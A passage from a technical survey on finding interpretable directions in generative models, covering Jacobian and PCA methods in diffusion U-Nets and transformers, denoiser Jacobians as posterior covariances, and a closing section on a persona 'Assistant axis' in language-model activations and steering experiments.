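The pixel distance between two noisy images is a poor guide to what the images show, because much of it comes from the noise. Park and colleagues therefore measure a change in $x_t$ by how far it moves the bottleneck activations $h_t$, which gives a pullback metric on the noisy images. Their Jacobian is

$$J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} .$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ are the changes to the noisy image that move the bottleneck most, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are the resulting moves in h-space. Park and colleagues' ranking doesn't depend on how strongly the other half of the network, from the bottleneck to the noise estimate, responds. Haas and colleagues had differentiated that half.

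To edit a photograph, they proceed as follows:

1. Run DDIM backwards to find the starting noise $x_T$ that reproduces the photograph.
2. Denoise $x_T$ as usual until a chosen timestep $t$.
3. Compute the leading $v_i$ there, using the block power iteration of Haas and colleagues.
4. Move $x_t$ along one of them.
5. Denoise the result to the end.

On a consumer graphics card, finding three directions takes about 10 seconds and finding 50 takes three to four minutes.

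Simply adding a multiple of $v$ to $x_t$ sometimes gave noisy images. Park and colleagues instead used

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \gamma\left[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t + v) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Since $v$ is a small step, the bracket is approximately the Jacobian of the noise estimate times $v$. The image therefore moves along the network's response to $v$, not along $v$ itself. The edits had similar meanings but better quality, and the researchers write that they do not know why.

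Park and colleagues found that editing along random directions severely distorted the images. When they projected a random direction onto the span of their leading vectors $v_i$, the edit changed attributes such as pose without distortion. A projected random direction is an arbitrary mixture of the $v_i$, so this control is stronger evidence for the subspace as a whole than for any single axis.

In November 2026, *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* also measured distances between noisy latents using the activations in the bottleneck and the downsampling half of the network.

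### Early edits, late edits and transfer

Edits at $t = T$, the start of generation, changed coarse attributes, such as age or an animal's species, while later edits, at $0.6T$, changed details such as nose colour and facial expression. The vectors themselves also consist mostly of broad, smooth patterns at $T$ and contain more fine detail later.

Park and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned by the leading $u_i$ of 15 different images, using the geodesic distance that Choi and colleagues had used in StyleGAN2. The subspaces were most alike at $T$ and became less alike as generation went on.

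This determines whether a direction found in one image can edit another. Suppose someone has found a vector that makes one person's hair curly and wants to use it on nine other photographs. The method takes the matching direction $u$ in h-space and projects it onto the leading left singular vectors of the new image, the columns of $U'$:

$$u' = U' U'^\top u .$$

It then converts $u'$ back into a change to the new noisy image. If $u$ has components of 0.8 and 0.5 along two of the columns and none along the others, the projection keeps 94 per cent of its length. If those components are 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps 22 per cent, and the projected vector may not make hair curly.

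In the published examples, transferring a direction from one image to others gave consistent edits at $T$ but unsatisfactory ones at $0.6T$. Fine changes appear at the timesteps where transfer works poorly, so making them requires finding a new direction for each image.

The training data affects how much the subspaces change during generation. They stayed more similar across timesteps in a model trained on aligned celebrity faces than in one trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of a thousand kinds of object. This is consistent with Haas's difficulty with churches and bedrooms, although Park and colleagues compared timesteps rather than different images.

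### How the prompt turns the axes

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model that denoises a compressed version of the image. The prompt is an input to the U-Net, so the Jacobian depends on the prompt. Park and colleagues used a prompt only when computing the directions, and inverted and generated the images without text guidance.

With the prompt "Lion", each of the three leading directions made the animal more lion-like. With "Chimpanzee", the five leading directions gave different results, all related to chimpanzees. With "Zebra", the five leading directions gave similar results, even though the vectors are perpendicular and so are the moves they cause at the bottleneck. Perpendicular directions can therefore make changes that a person would give the same name.

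The researchers also compared the subspaces for 50 image captions. Captions with similar meanings, as scored by CLIP, gave similar subspaces, especially early in generation. From about $0.7T$ onward, the subspaces for different captions became more similar, so the prompt had less influence on the later directions.

The directions depend on the prompt, which limits their reuse. In their earlier paper, Park and colleagues averaged the directions of individual images into global ones, and *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* also describes this procedure. In Stable Diffusion, Park and colleagues found global directions only within a single prompt. One such direction zoomed out in several images generated from the same prompt.

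### Failed edits and names given by hand

An edit that added a beard also turned a woman into a man. Park and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, in which women rarely have beards. In Stable Diffusion, the image sometimes changed abruptly partway through an edit. Directions computed at the earliest timestep, $T$, also caused drastic, unexpected changes except in landscapes, which is a serious limitation because broad changes require an early timestep.

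Prompts could also change an image too much or too little. Prompts about a pose or an action sometimes changed the subject's identity, and other prompts changed the background. Turning a giraffe into a tiger worked poorly because their shapes differ too much.

The researchers interpreted the published edits by hand and gave them captions such as "age" and "species". They did not count how many of the 50 directions had a recognisable effect. *SCALEX* argues that relying on manual inspection makes such methods hard to use for large-scale analysis.

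### ELROND: differences between images of one prompt

A prompt such as "A picture of a cat" can produce thousands of different cats. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, used these differences to find directions in the prompt embedding, the vectors into which a text encoder turns the words. Their method, first posted in February 2026, has five steps:

1. Generate 10,000 images from one prompt.
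2. Choose two of them, add noise to one, and have the model estimate the clean image.
3. Compute the squared difference between this estimate and the other image, and differentiate it with respect to the embedding of the word "cat".
4. Repeat this for thousands of pairs and collect the gradients.
5. Decompose the gradients with PCA or a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each gradient from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. Here it used 32 of 2,048 entries for each gradient. Unlike principal components, the entries need not be perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one of the resulting directions to the embedding of "cat" edits the picture.

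Each gradient is a vector-Jacobian product. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the clean estimate $\hat z$ with respect to the word's embedding, and $z'$ is the other image, then

$$g = 2J^\top(\hat z - z') .$$

A change that the word cannot control contributes nothing to the gradient, since $J^\top$ maps it to zero. If $J$ were the same for all pairs and the differences $\hat z - z'$ had covariance $R$, the gradients would have covariance $4J^\top R J$. If $R$ were the identity, PCA would return the right singular vectors of $J$. Real cats vary much more in some ways than in others, so PCA favours directions that both strongly affect the picture and match the ways the generated cats differ. The method therefore combines variation and sensitivity, which PCA and the Jacobian measured separately in h-space.

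For the large models, Skierś and colleagues collected gradients only at the highest noise level, where the prompt has the most influence. The noisy image contains very little information at that level, so the network's estimate should be close to an average cat. Each gradient then mostly describes how one particular cat differs from the average.

### Tests of the recovered directions

Skierś and colleagues first trained a small model for which they knew the correct subspaces. It generated squares that varied in three colour values, triangles that varied in colour and size, and circles that varied in colour, size and position. These subspaces of its 64-dimensional embedding therefore had three, four and six dimensions. The method estimated three, four and eight, and the subspaces it recovered contained 94 to 97 per cent of the correct ones.

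The two extra dimensions for circles were apparently real, since moving along them changed the picture six to nine times as much as moving in random directions. The model had therefore learned to respond to inputs that had no meaning in the training data. However, the test compares whole subspaces, so it shows that size and colour lie somewhere in the recovered space, but not that any one principal component changes only size.

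The main experiments used SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and SDXL-DMD, a faster distilled version whose images are less varied. PCA kept 65 to 95 components per concept, and the sparse autoencoders used 1,425 to 1,880 of their entries. Moving the embedding along a discovered direction changed the picture about three times as much as a random move of the same length. For cats, the average change on DreamSim, a perceptual distance, was 0.230 for discovered directions and 0.068 for random moves.

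The researchers then tried to restore the variety that distillation had removed. They added three random directions at a time to the prompt embedding of SDXL-DMD and computed the FID between the results and images from SDXL:

| Concept | No edit | SliderSpace | ELROND, PCA | ELROND, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.6 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 26.4 |
| Cat | 38.8 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 19.9 |
| Dog | 50.3 | 38.3 | 33.0 | 25.1 |
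| Monster | 104.0 | 136.9 | 107.5 | 99.6 |
| Person | 86.9 | 41.5 | 47.4 | 38.9 |

The sparse autoencoder did best for every concept. PCA made the dogs much more varied, covering 72 per cent of the range of SDXL's dogs, up from 21 per cent without edits. But the share of dogs that looked like SDXL's fell from 14 to 8 per cent, so PCA added variety partly by producing pictures that SDXL would be unlikely to make.

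*SliderSpace* (2025), the competing method in the table, also starts from a single prompt. According to *RankT2I* (2026), *SliderSpace* runs PCA on the CLIP features of generated images and trains a slider for each component. Skierś and colleagues object that CLIP arranges images differently from the generator. When they moved the prompt embedding in a straight line, for example from "Person" to "Old person", the images followed such an indirect path through CLIP's feature space that the distance between its ends was only 17 per cent of its length.

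This is weaker evidence of curvature than it looks. Successive steps along the paths had an average cosine of −0.47, so the paths zigzagged. Independent fluctuations around a straight line would also give about −0.5 if they were larger than the steps along the line. The measurement may therefore show mainly that CLIP's features fluctuate over short distances.

With equal computing time, ELROND produced more varied images than SliderSpace for four of the five concepts, but less varied images for the fifth, cars. In a separate study, 40 people made 764 comparisons between collages and preferred ELROND's for diversity and creativity. They did not try to name the directions, so the study does not measure interpretability.

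A vision-language model judged what had changed in 300 pairs of images per method. It chose the concept's own attributes, rather than the background, composition or style, as the main difference in 97 per cent of the PCA pairs and 98 per cent of the sparse autoencoder pairs. This shows that the edits mostly affected the cat or the car, but not that each direction changed a single attribute. Skierś and colleagues report that some directions had no clear interpretation, did almost nothing or produced chaotic textures. In a picture with two subjects, a strong edit to one sometimes changed the other.

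*Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more direct way to generate varied images. The method computes the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian of the noise estimate with respect to the prompt embedding, then gives each image in a batch its own set of perpendicular directions. It needs as few as one Jacobian calculation per prompt and no collection of images.

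On SDXL, the singular vectors lowered the average similarity between images of the same caption from 0.69 to 0.56, compared with 0.63 and 0.64 for two competing methods. They also reduced agreement with the caption slightly more than those methods did. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the competing methods gave more variety. When the model had to fill in only a masked region, the singular vectors gave the most variety on both models. Dehayem Kenfouo and colleagues measured variety and did not try to name the directions.

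### Generators without a bottleneck

Diffusion transformers had become a dominant family of image generators by 2026, according to *Generative Models* (2026). The text-to-image models Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX both use them (*ConceptAttention*, 2025). One can compute a Jacobian inside a transformer, but it is hard to know which layer should define the distance.

In a U-Net, the bottleneck is an obvious place to look for directions, but a diffusion transformer has no such layer, as *Automated Learning of Semantic Embedding Representations for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the sizes for a typical model, which compresses a 256×256 image to a 32×32 grid with four channels, or 4,096 numbers. Cutting the grid into 2×2 patches gives 256 of them. If the model represents each patch by 1,152 numbers, as the largest of the original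 diffusion transformers does, every block works on 294,912 numbers, 72 times as many as the model's input, so no layer forces the model to summarise the picture. Park and colleagues left open whether transformer features have the simple geometry that their method needs.

Directions in the prompt avoid this problem. Skierś and colleagues applied ELROND to FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and found directions that change a car's style or a dog's breed, make a dog lie down, or show a person from behind. These are selected examples without measurements. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the text embeddings of another FLUX model and used it to control a smile. *RankT2I* (August 2026) also finds directions in FLUX models, without training.

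Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, studied the vector that specifies which class a diffusion transformer should draw. A U-Net receives such information at several image scales, but these transformers receive it as one vector that adjusts every block. Only 15 to 20 of the vector's 1,152 entries carried most of the variance between classes.

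Setting the 448 smallest entries to zero barely changed one model's FID, from 7.17 to 7.21, while removing the eight largest raised it to 524. The vectors for different classes had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so their largest entries must be nearly the same for every class. Removing those entries gives the network an input unlike anything in its training, which could raise the FID even if they don't distinguish the classes. The concentration of variance is better evidence that a few entries distinguish the classes, and it suggests that PCA on these vectors would need only a few components.

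*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) found a similar concentration in FLUX models, where a few activation channels have exceptionally large values. Copying these channels from one prompt's generation into another's transferred chosen attributes between the images.

### A leading direction that turns

In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) examined the Jacobian from latent code to image in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. The full matrix was too large to compute, so they chose a small set of random perpendicular directions, changed the code slightly along each one, and measured how the image changed. They then found the combination of these directions that changed the image most.

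This leading direction accounted for 58 to 60 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values within the random subspace. The full Jacobian probably also stretches some directions much more than others. If it stretched a great many equally, each axis of a small random subspace would contain a similar mixture of them, and no axis would stand out.

The researchers measured how quickly the leading direction turned as the code moved, and how much fine detail there was in the image change it produced. For ordinary prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5, the two had a rank correlation of 0.41, so the direction tended to turn faster where it changed finer details. For prompts that described impossible things, such as a melting chair or a chicken with teeth, the correlation was only 0.08. It also fell by 40 per cent in FLUX.1. However, the published formula for turning does not correct for the arbitrary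 sign of a singular vector, so a change of sign alone would count as a large turn.

Liang and colleagues interpret the lower correlation as a sign of curvature that no longer helps to encode detail, and propose using it to detect failed images. Their measure, the speed of turning divided by the amount of detail, separated impossible images from ordinary ones with a score of 0.816, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The logarithm of how much the Jacobian expands volume scored 0.199, so reversing it would give 0.801, almost as good as their own measure, although they write that it fails at this task.

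The leading direction depends on both the code and the prompt, which is the more important result for editing. Even with the same starting noise, the leading directions for an ordinary prompt and its impossible counterpart had an average cosine of 0.73, or an angle of about 43 degrees. Liang and colleagues call this stable, and it is far from random, but an editor who reused one prompt's direction with the other would move partly along other axes. They did not name the leading direction or test whether it changed the same attribute in different images.

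## When the Jacobian is itself a covariance: denoisers

PCA and the Jacobian gave different directions in h-space, but they agree for another Jacobian in the same diffusion model. This one is the derivative of the estimated clean image with respect to the noisy image, whereas Park and colleagues took the derivative of the bottleneck activations. If the estimate is as accurate as possible, this Jacobian is a covariance matrix divided by a constant, so its leading singular vectors are also principal components.

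### The average of the possible clean images

Suppose that $x = x_0 + \text{noise}$, where $x_0$ is a clean image and the noise is Gaussian, with variance $s^2$ in every pixel. Many clean images could have led to the same $x$. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x] .$$

A network that computes this average exactly is an ideal denoiser, and the training of a diffusion model pushes its clean estimate toward it.

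By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate $x_0$ is proportional to $p(x_0)\exp(-\|x-x_0\|^2/2s^2)$. If $x$ moves slightly, the logarithm of this expression changes at the rate $(x_0-x)/s^2$. The probabilities must still sum to one, which subtracts the average of that rate, $(D(x)-x)/s^2$. What remains is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x_0 \mid x) = \frac{x_0 - D(x)}{s^2},$$

so a small step in $x$ makes the candidates that lie in the direction of the step more likely. The Jacobian of the average is therefore

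$$J = \frac{\partial D}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[x_0\,(x_0 - D(x))^\top \mid x\right] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x)}{s^2} .$$

The last step works because $x_0 - D(x)$ averages to zero, so subtracting $D(x)$ from the first $x_0$ doesn't change the result. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (Manor and Michaeli, 2023) proved this identity as the first of a series of relations between a denoiser's derivatives and the distribution of possible clean images. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) derived it for the mixtures of image and noise in flow matching, where only the constant differs.

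A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the eigenvectors of $J$ are also its left and right singular vectors. The leading eigenvector is the direction in which the clean image is most uncertain. Adding a small multiple of it to the noisy image moves the estimate in the same direction. The earlier identity, $C = JJ^\top$, required a nearly linear network, but this one holds even when $D$ is strongly nonlinear.

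### A Gaussian example

Let the clean data have two independent coordinates with mean zero and variances of 100 and 1. For a coordinate with variance $v$, the best estimate is the noisy value times $v/(v+s^2)$, which is also the eigenvalue of $J$. Multiplying it by $s^2$ gives the variance that remains once $x$ is known:

| Noise variance $s^2$ | Eigenvalues of $J$ | Remaining variances |
|---|---|---|
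| 10,000 | 0.0099 and 0.0001 | 99 and 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 9.1 and 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.99 and 0.50 |

Under heavy noise, $x$ contains little information about the clean data, so almost any point in the dataset could have produced it, and the axes are the dataset's ordinary principal components. As the noise decreases, the remaining variances become more equal, with their ratio falling from about 100 to 10 and then to 2.

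For Gaussian data, $J$ is the same at every $x$. For real images it varies, because only some noisy images could plausibly have come from several different clean images. Suppose a clean value is either −5 or 5, with equal probability, and the noise has variance 4. At $x = 0$ both values are equally likely, their variance is 25, and the derivative of the estimate is $25/4 = 6.25$. At $x = 5$ the clean value is almost certainly 5, and the derivative is about 0.0001. A large eigenvalue therefore marks a point where a small change to the noisy image can determine which of several outcomes results.

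### Posterior principal components

Manor and Michaeli used the identity to show what a denoiser is unsure about. Since $J$ is symmetric, power iteration needs only products with $J$, not with $J^\top$, and they approximated these by running the denoiser twice:

$$Jv \approx \frac{D(x + cv) - D(x)}{c} .$$

This avoids the backward pass. It cut memory use by a factor of six for one denoiser and a patch of 80×92 pixels. To restrict the search to a chosen region, we can set the entries of $v$ outside that region to zero in every round.

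On heavily noised portraits, the components changed the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips or how far the mouth was open. On other images, they changed the cracks in an old vase, a tiger's stripes or the size of cells under a microscope. The researchers recognised these changes by eye, as in the earlier work. But these changes have a definite statistical meaning, because they are the main ways the true image may differ from the estimate.

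A principal component does not indicate how likely each point along it is. Manor and Michaeli therefore took higher derivatives of the denoiser, which give the skewness and tail heaviness of the distribution along a component. For a noisy handwritten digit that could have been a 4 or a 9, the estimated distribution along the third component had two peaks. The denoiser's output lay between the peaks and was less likely than the digit at either peak.

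The theory covers only Gaussian noise that is independent across pixels and has a known variance. For the microscope images, the researchers had to estimate the variance, and the results still looked plausible. *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components* (2023) instead trained a network to output the components directly, which requires matched pairs of degraded and original images. Each degraded image has only one known original, so a single pair can't show how the errors vary.

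### LOCO Edit

In 2024, *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* used the same Jacobian for editing. The researchers first measured its rank, roughly the number of non-negligible singular values, at noise levels from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). In every model they tested, the rank was less than a tenth of the number of dimensions between noise levels 0.2 and 0.7, and almost full near 0 and 1. The models included transformers, so this approach doesn't need a bottleneck.

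The Gaussian example explains the high rank at low noise, where all the eigenvalues approach one. At high noise, an ideal denoiser's eigenvalues should be most unequal. The high rank there may instead come from the formula for the clean estimate, which divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and so magnifies the network's small errors near pure noise.

LOCO Edit changes one region of a photograph in a single step:

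1. Run DDIM backwards from the photograph to a noise level between 0.5 and 0.7.
2. Compute the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian for the pixels inside the region.
3. Choose one and remove the part of it that would change the pixels outside, as LowRankGAN does.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the noisy image and denoise it to the end.

The low rank makes the third step affordable, because only a few directions affect the outside pixels noticeably.

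The researchers also reported that the clean estimate is close to linear in the noisy image, even for steps of 40 units. They tested this by comparing the actual estimate after a step with the linear prediction. Both include the unedited estimate, so if the step changed the estimate only slightly, they would look alike even if that change were poorly predicted.

They argue that a direction found in one image works on others because it does not depend on the clean estimate. But the direction comes from the Jacobian at one noisy image, and a different noisy image has different possible clean images, so whether the direction works on other images has to be tested.

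### Larger eigenvalues in better generators

Graikos and colleagues compared the Jacobians of three diffusion transformers trained on ImageNet: SiT-S, the much larger SiT-XL, and a version of SiT-XL also trained to align its internal features with those of another network. They computed the ten leading eigenvectors for 100 images at each of 19 noise levels. The models with better FIDs had larger eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle stages of generation. Moving along the eigenvectors also changed the clean estimate more, and more sharply, in the larger models. The researchers did not name these changes.

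The three models had almost the same denoising error, so the error alone could not be used to tell which one generated better images. For an ideal denoiser, the expected squared error is $s^2$ times the sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. Since the errors are nearly equal, the sums should be too. Either the smaller eigenvalues make up for the difference in the larger ones, or the identity doesn't hold exactly for all three models and some of these Jacobians are inaccurate measures of the model's uncertainty.

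To test whether the eigenvalues matter, Graikos and colleagues changed them during training. They took the error $r = D(x) - x_0$, moved the noisy input a small distance $\delta$ against it, and trained the network to produce the same clean image from the shifted input. To first order, this penalises

$$\| r - \delta J r \|^2 ,$$

which is zero when $J$ stretches the error by a factor of $1/\delta$. The identity explains why this mostly enlarges the leading eigenvalues. The errors of an ideal denoiser have covariance $s^2 J$, so they point mainly along its leading eigenvectors. In the Gaussian example with $s^2 = 10$, the squared error is ten times as large along the first axis as along the second.

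This lowered the FID of SiT-S from 59.8 to 54.4. Perturbing the input in random directions, which makes the network less sensitive overall, lowered it to about 56.1. Combining the two lowered it to 52.4. With strong guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the effect of the class label, the improvement was much smaller, from 13.0 to 12.3. Raising the eigenvalues too much gave worse results than raising them moderately.

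These experiments show that training with such perturbations helps, but they don't show that the leading eigenvalues fully explain why. The random perturbations improved the FID without changing the ten largest eigenvalues. Moving the input against the error also gives the network information about the clean image, which may affect training in other ways.

### Tracing eigenvectors to parts of a model

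Eigenvectors show how a denoiser responds, but in a large network it is hard to tell what produces them. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, built a denoiser simple enough to trace where its eigenvectors come from. It represents an image as $\Phi z$, a sum of small patches such as short edges. The columns of $\Phi$ are the patches, and the entries of $z$ measure how strongly each one is active. Most entries are zero. A learned matrix $M$ describes which patches tend to be active together.

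For a noisy image, the model searches for the $z$ that best balances three aims: matching the image, using few patches, and respecting $M$. If $A$ is the set of active patches, one can rewrite the published Jacobian as

$$J = \Phi_A W_A^{-1} \Phi_A^\top, \qquad W_A = \Phi_A^\top\Phi_A + s^2\gamma M_A ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned number that depends on the noise level. If $M$ were zero, $J$ would simply project the image onto the active patches. Every eigenvalue would be 0 or 1, and no active direction would rank above another. The ranking therefore comes from $M$.

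Take two active edges that do not overlap, and suppose that $M$ favours them together, so that

$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Moving along the leading axis then strengthens both edges together, with an eigenvalue of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. Moving along the other axis strengthens one edge while weakening the other, with an eigenvalue of $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$.

After training on natural photographs, $M$ linked edges that lie along a common line. On a picture of separate line segments, the leading eigenvectors filled the gaps between segments that formed a hidden contour. A standard U-Net produced similar eigenvectors. In the simpler model, Yun and colleagues found that the patches involved lay on the contour and were aligned with it.

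In a version trained on faces, the eigenvectors made coordinated changes, such as shifting both eyes. About 30 per cent of the patches in this model were almost blank, so they added almost nothing directly to the picture. Removing their influence made denoising much worse under heavy noise. The eigenvectors still followed the contours, but their changes were no longer coordinated across the face. These patches apparently keep distant parts of the face consistent.

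This is the most complete explanation of where a denoiser's leading axes come from, but it applies to a small model. On small images, that model denoised about as well as a U-Net with a similar number of parameters. The U-Net has similar eigenvectors but may compute them differently.

### When the Jacobian is not symmetric

A trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser, and nothing forces its Jacobian to be symmetric. Take the Gaussian example with $s^2 = 1$ and add an error of 0.2 in one corner:

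$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are still 0.99 and 0.5, and the leading eigenvector still lies along the first axis. But the leading right singular vector is now 15 degrees from that axis, and the leading left singular vector is 7 degrees from it. Manor and Michaeli, as well as Graikos and colleagues, use power iteration with $J$ alone, which converges to the eigenvector. Iteration with $J^\top J$ converges to the right singular vector.

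In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) took a U-Net trained on small celebrity photographs and split the Jacobian of its noise estimate into symmetric and antisymmetric parts to measure its asymmetry. The Jacobian was close to symmetric, but less so at the stage of generation where one singular value rose far above the rest. Removing the antisymmetric part hardly changed two measures of how evenly the singular values are spread, with correlations of about 0.99. Those measures don't show whether the singular vectors changed direction.

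*JIVE* measured the angle between the leading eigenvector and the leading singular vectors at 500 starting points in each model. The vectors were closely aligned in models that generate an image in many steps, but less so in distilled models, where the right singular vector deviated most.

This difference makes sense because all the measurements were at pure noise, where $x$ contains no information about the image. An ideal denoiser would return the same average picture for any noise, so its Jacobian would be zero. A distilled model must produce a finished image from that noise in one to four steps, so its output has to depend strongly on $x$. It isn't computing an average, so the identity doesn't apply to it.

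### Varying the images of a distilled model

The leading singular vectors can still be used to make a distilled model's images more varied. *JIVE* moves the starting noise once, in a random direction within the span of the leading right singular vectors, and then generates the image as usual.

In FLUX.1-schnell, the starting code has 65,536 numbers at a resolution of 512×512, so its typical length is 256. The main test used four singular vectors and a step of only 12 units. Over 1,632 prompts with 16 images each, the average Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct images in a batch, rose from 3.2 to 4.4. OSCAR, which pushes the images in a batch apart, reached 3.3, and CADS, which adds noise to the prompt, reached 5.1.

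The extra variety reduced quality. An automatic image-quality score fell from 0.671 to 0.612, while CADS left it about the same. A score that predicts human preferences also fell, from 29.7 to 26.9. But *JIVE* kept the images closer to the prompt than CADS did. *JIVE* treats the leading vectors as a group and does not identify what each one changes.

Replacing the full calculation with a single product takes less computation. Multiplying a random vector once by $J^\top J$ gave a vector with 92 per cent of its squared length in the four leading right singular directions, compared with 7 per cent after multiplying by $J$ alone. Some of this gap would exist even if $J$ were symmetric, because $J^\top J$ applies the stretching twice.

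### A denoiser that fits its training images too well

Even a perfectly trained network would have a problem. With a finite training set, the network with the lowest training loss memorises the training photographs, so they are the only clean images possible under what it has learned. Its principal components would describe differences between those photographs, and the covariance would be nearly zero once the noise was low enough to single out one of them. Directions that lead to new images therefore depend on the network not reaching this optimum.

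Jaziri and colleagues studied networks that had partly memorised their training data. During each generation run, one singular value of the noise estimate's Jacobian rose above the others and then fell back. The rise and fall were stronger in runs that ended in a copy of a training photograph.

The leading direction has a different meaning here than in the work on clean estimates. The noise estimate is $(x - D(x))/s$, so its Jacobian is $(I - J)/s$. In the Gaussian example at $s^2 = 10$, the eigenvalues 0.91 and 0.09 of $J$ become $0.09/s$ and $0.91/s$, which reverses their order. The order stayed the same in Haas and colleagues' method because they held the noisy image fixed. For an ideal denoiser, the leading direction of the noise estimate's Jacobian would be the one along which the clean image is least uncertain.

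To test whether this direction matters for copying, Jaziri and colleagues reversed the part of each model update along it. At a late training checkpoint, the share of copied images fell from 51.6 to 7.6 per cent.

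## Dominant axes in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It has no counterpart to the random code of an image generator, so PCA and the Jacobian have to work on activations. At every token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The final layer's version determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at some layer while the model generates text.

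### PCA on 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to map the characters that chatbots can play. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, with an AI model's help. For each role, three chatbots answered 240 questions under each of five instructions to play it, giving 1,200 responses per chatbot. A separate model judged whether the chatbot had played the role fully, partly while still identifying as an AI, or not at all in each response.

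The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the full responses, and did the same for the partial ones. Each role thus contributed up to two vectors, and PCA on these vectors gave the following components. The table shows two of the roles at each end:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components for 70% of variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
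| First component | bohemian, trickster / engineer, analyst | bohemian, wanderer / evaluator, examiner | ghost, hermit / interpreter, tutor |
| Second | chef, bartender / synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive / procrastinator, amateur | avatar, egregore / teenager, amateur |
| Third | archaeologist, collector / teacher, tutor | caregiver, counselor / hacker, spy | idealist, survivor / robot, mathematician |

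The first component separates fantastical or unconventional characters from roles that resemble a chatbot's normal manner. It is nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 between any two models. Later components agree less, and Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to the third components of the other two models.

Lu and colleagues also recorded each model's default activations, when it had no character to play. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues concluded that the first component roughly measures how similar a character is to the default Assistant.

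Some of the variance along the first component may come from the choice of samples. Many roles contributed both a full and a partial vector, which differ in whether the model still identifies as an AI. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a second analysis with 240 character traits gave a similar first component, running from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter.

These components describe differences between characters, and they accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations from ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

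### Reading an axis from a list of roles

People name a GANSpace component by moving a slider and describing how the image changes. Lu and colleagues instead looked at the roles with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to each component, which is quicker because every role already has a name.

A list of roles is also weaker evidence about what an edit would do, because it shows which samples differ along the axis but not how the text changes when the model moves along it. The equivalent for images would be to name a component from the unedited photographs at its two ends. The words for describing an axis are also limited to those on the list. Lu and colleagues called the second component of Qwen and Llama "collective to individual", and they put question marks after their labels for the third component in every model. They acknowledge that a more rigorous reading of these later components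 would need steering experiments.

They did run such experiments for the Assistant direction, but the vector they used was not the first component. It was the difference between two averages,

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}},$$

where the second average covers only full role-play. This is the same kind of labelled comparison that Haas and colleagues used for eyeglasses. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 in each model, so the two were less than 45 degrees apart. Both worked equally well for steering. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages because the first component of another model might measure something else. PCA suggested which comparison to make, and the comparison then supplied the direction.

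To test the direction, researchers asked the models to play roles close to the Assistant, such as economist or debugger. Qwen normally answered personal questions as a language model made by Alibaba. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered as an economist born in São Paulo or a software developer named Alex Carter. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

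The researchers also took the axis from trained chatbots and applied it to base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants. Steering toward the Assistant end made these models describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. The direction therefore has a similar but not identical meaning in base models.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues prevented the activations from falling below a threshold along the axis. This reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent in two of the models, without lowering their overall performance on four ability tests. Lu and colleagues tried many layers and thresholds and reported the best combination, so the improvement could be smaller on new prompts.

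### Who chooses the samples

PCA on a GAN uses codes sampled from a fixed distribution, so people influence the result mainly by choosing the training photographs. With a language model, someone has to choose the prompts, and this choice affects which direction becomes the first component.

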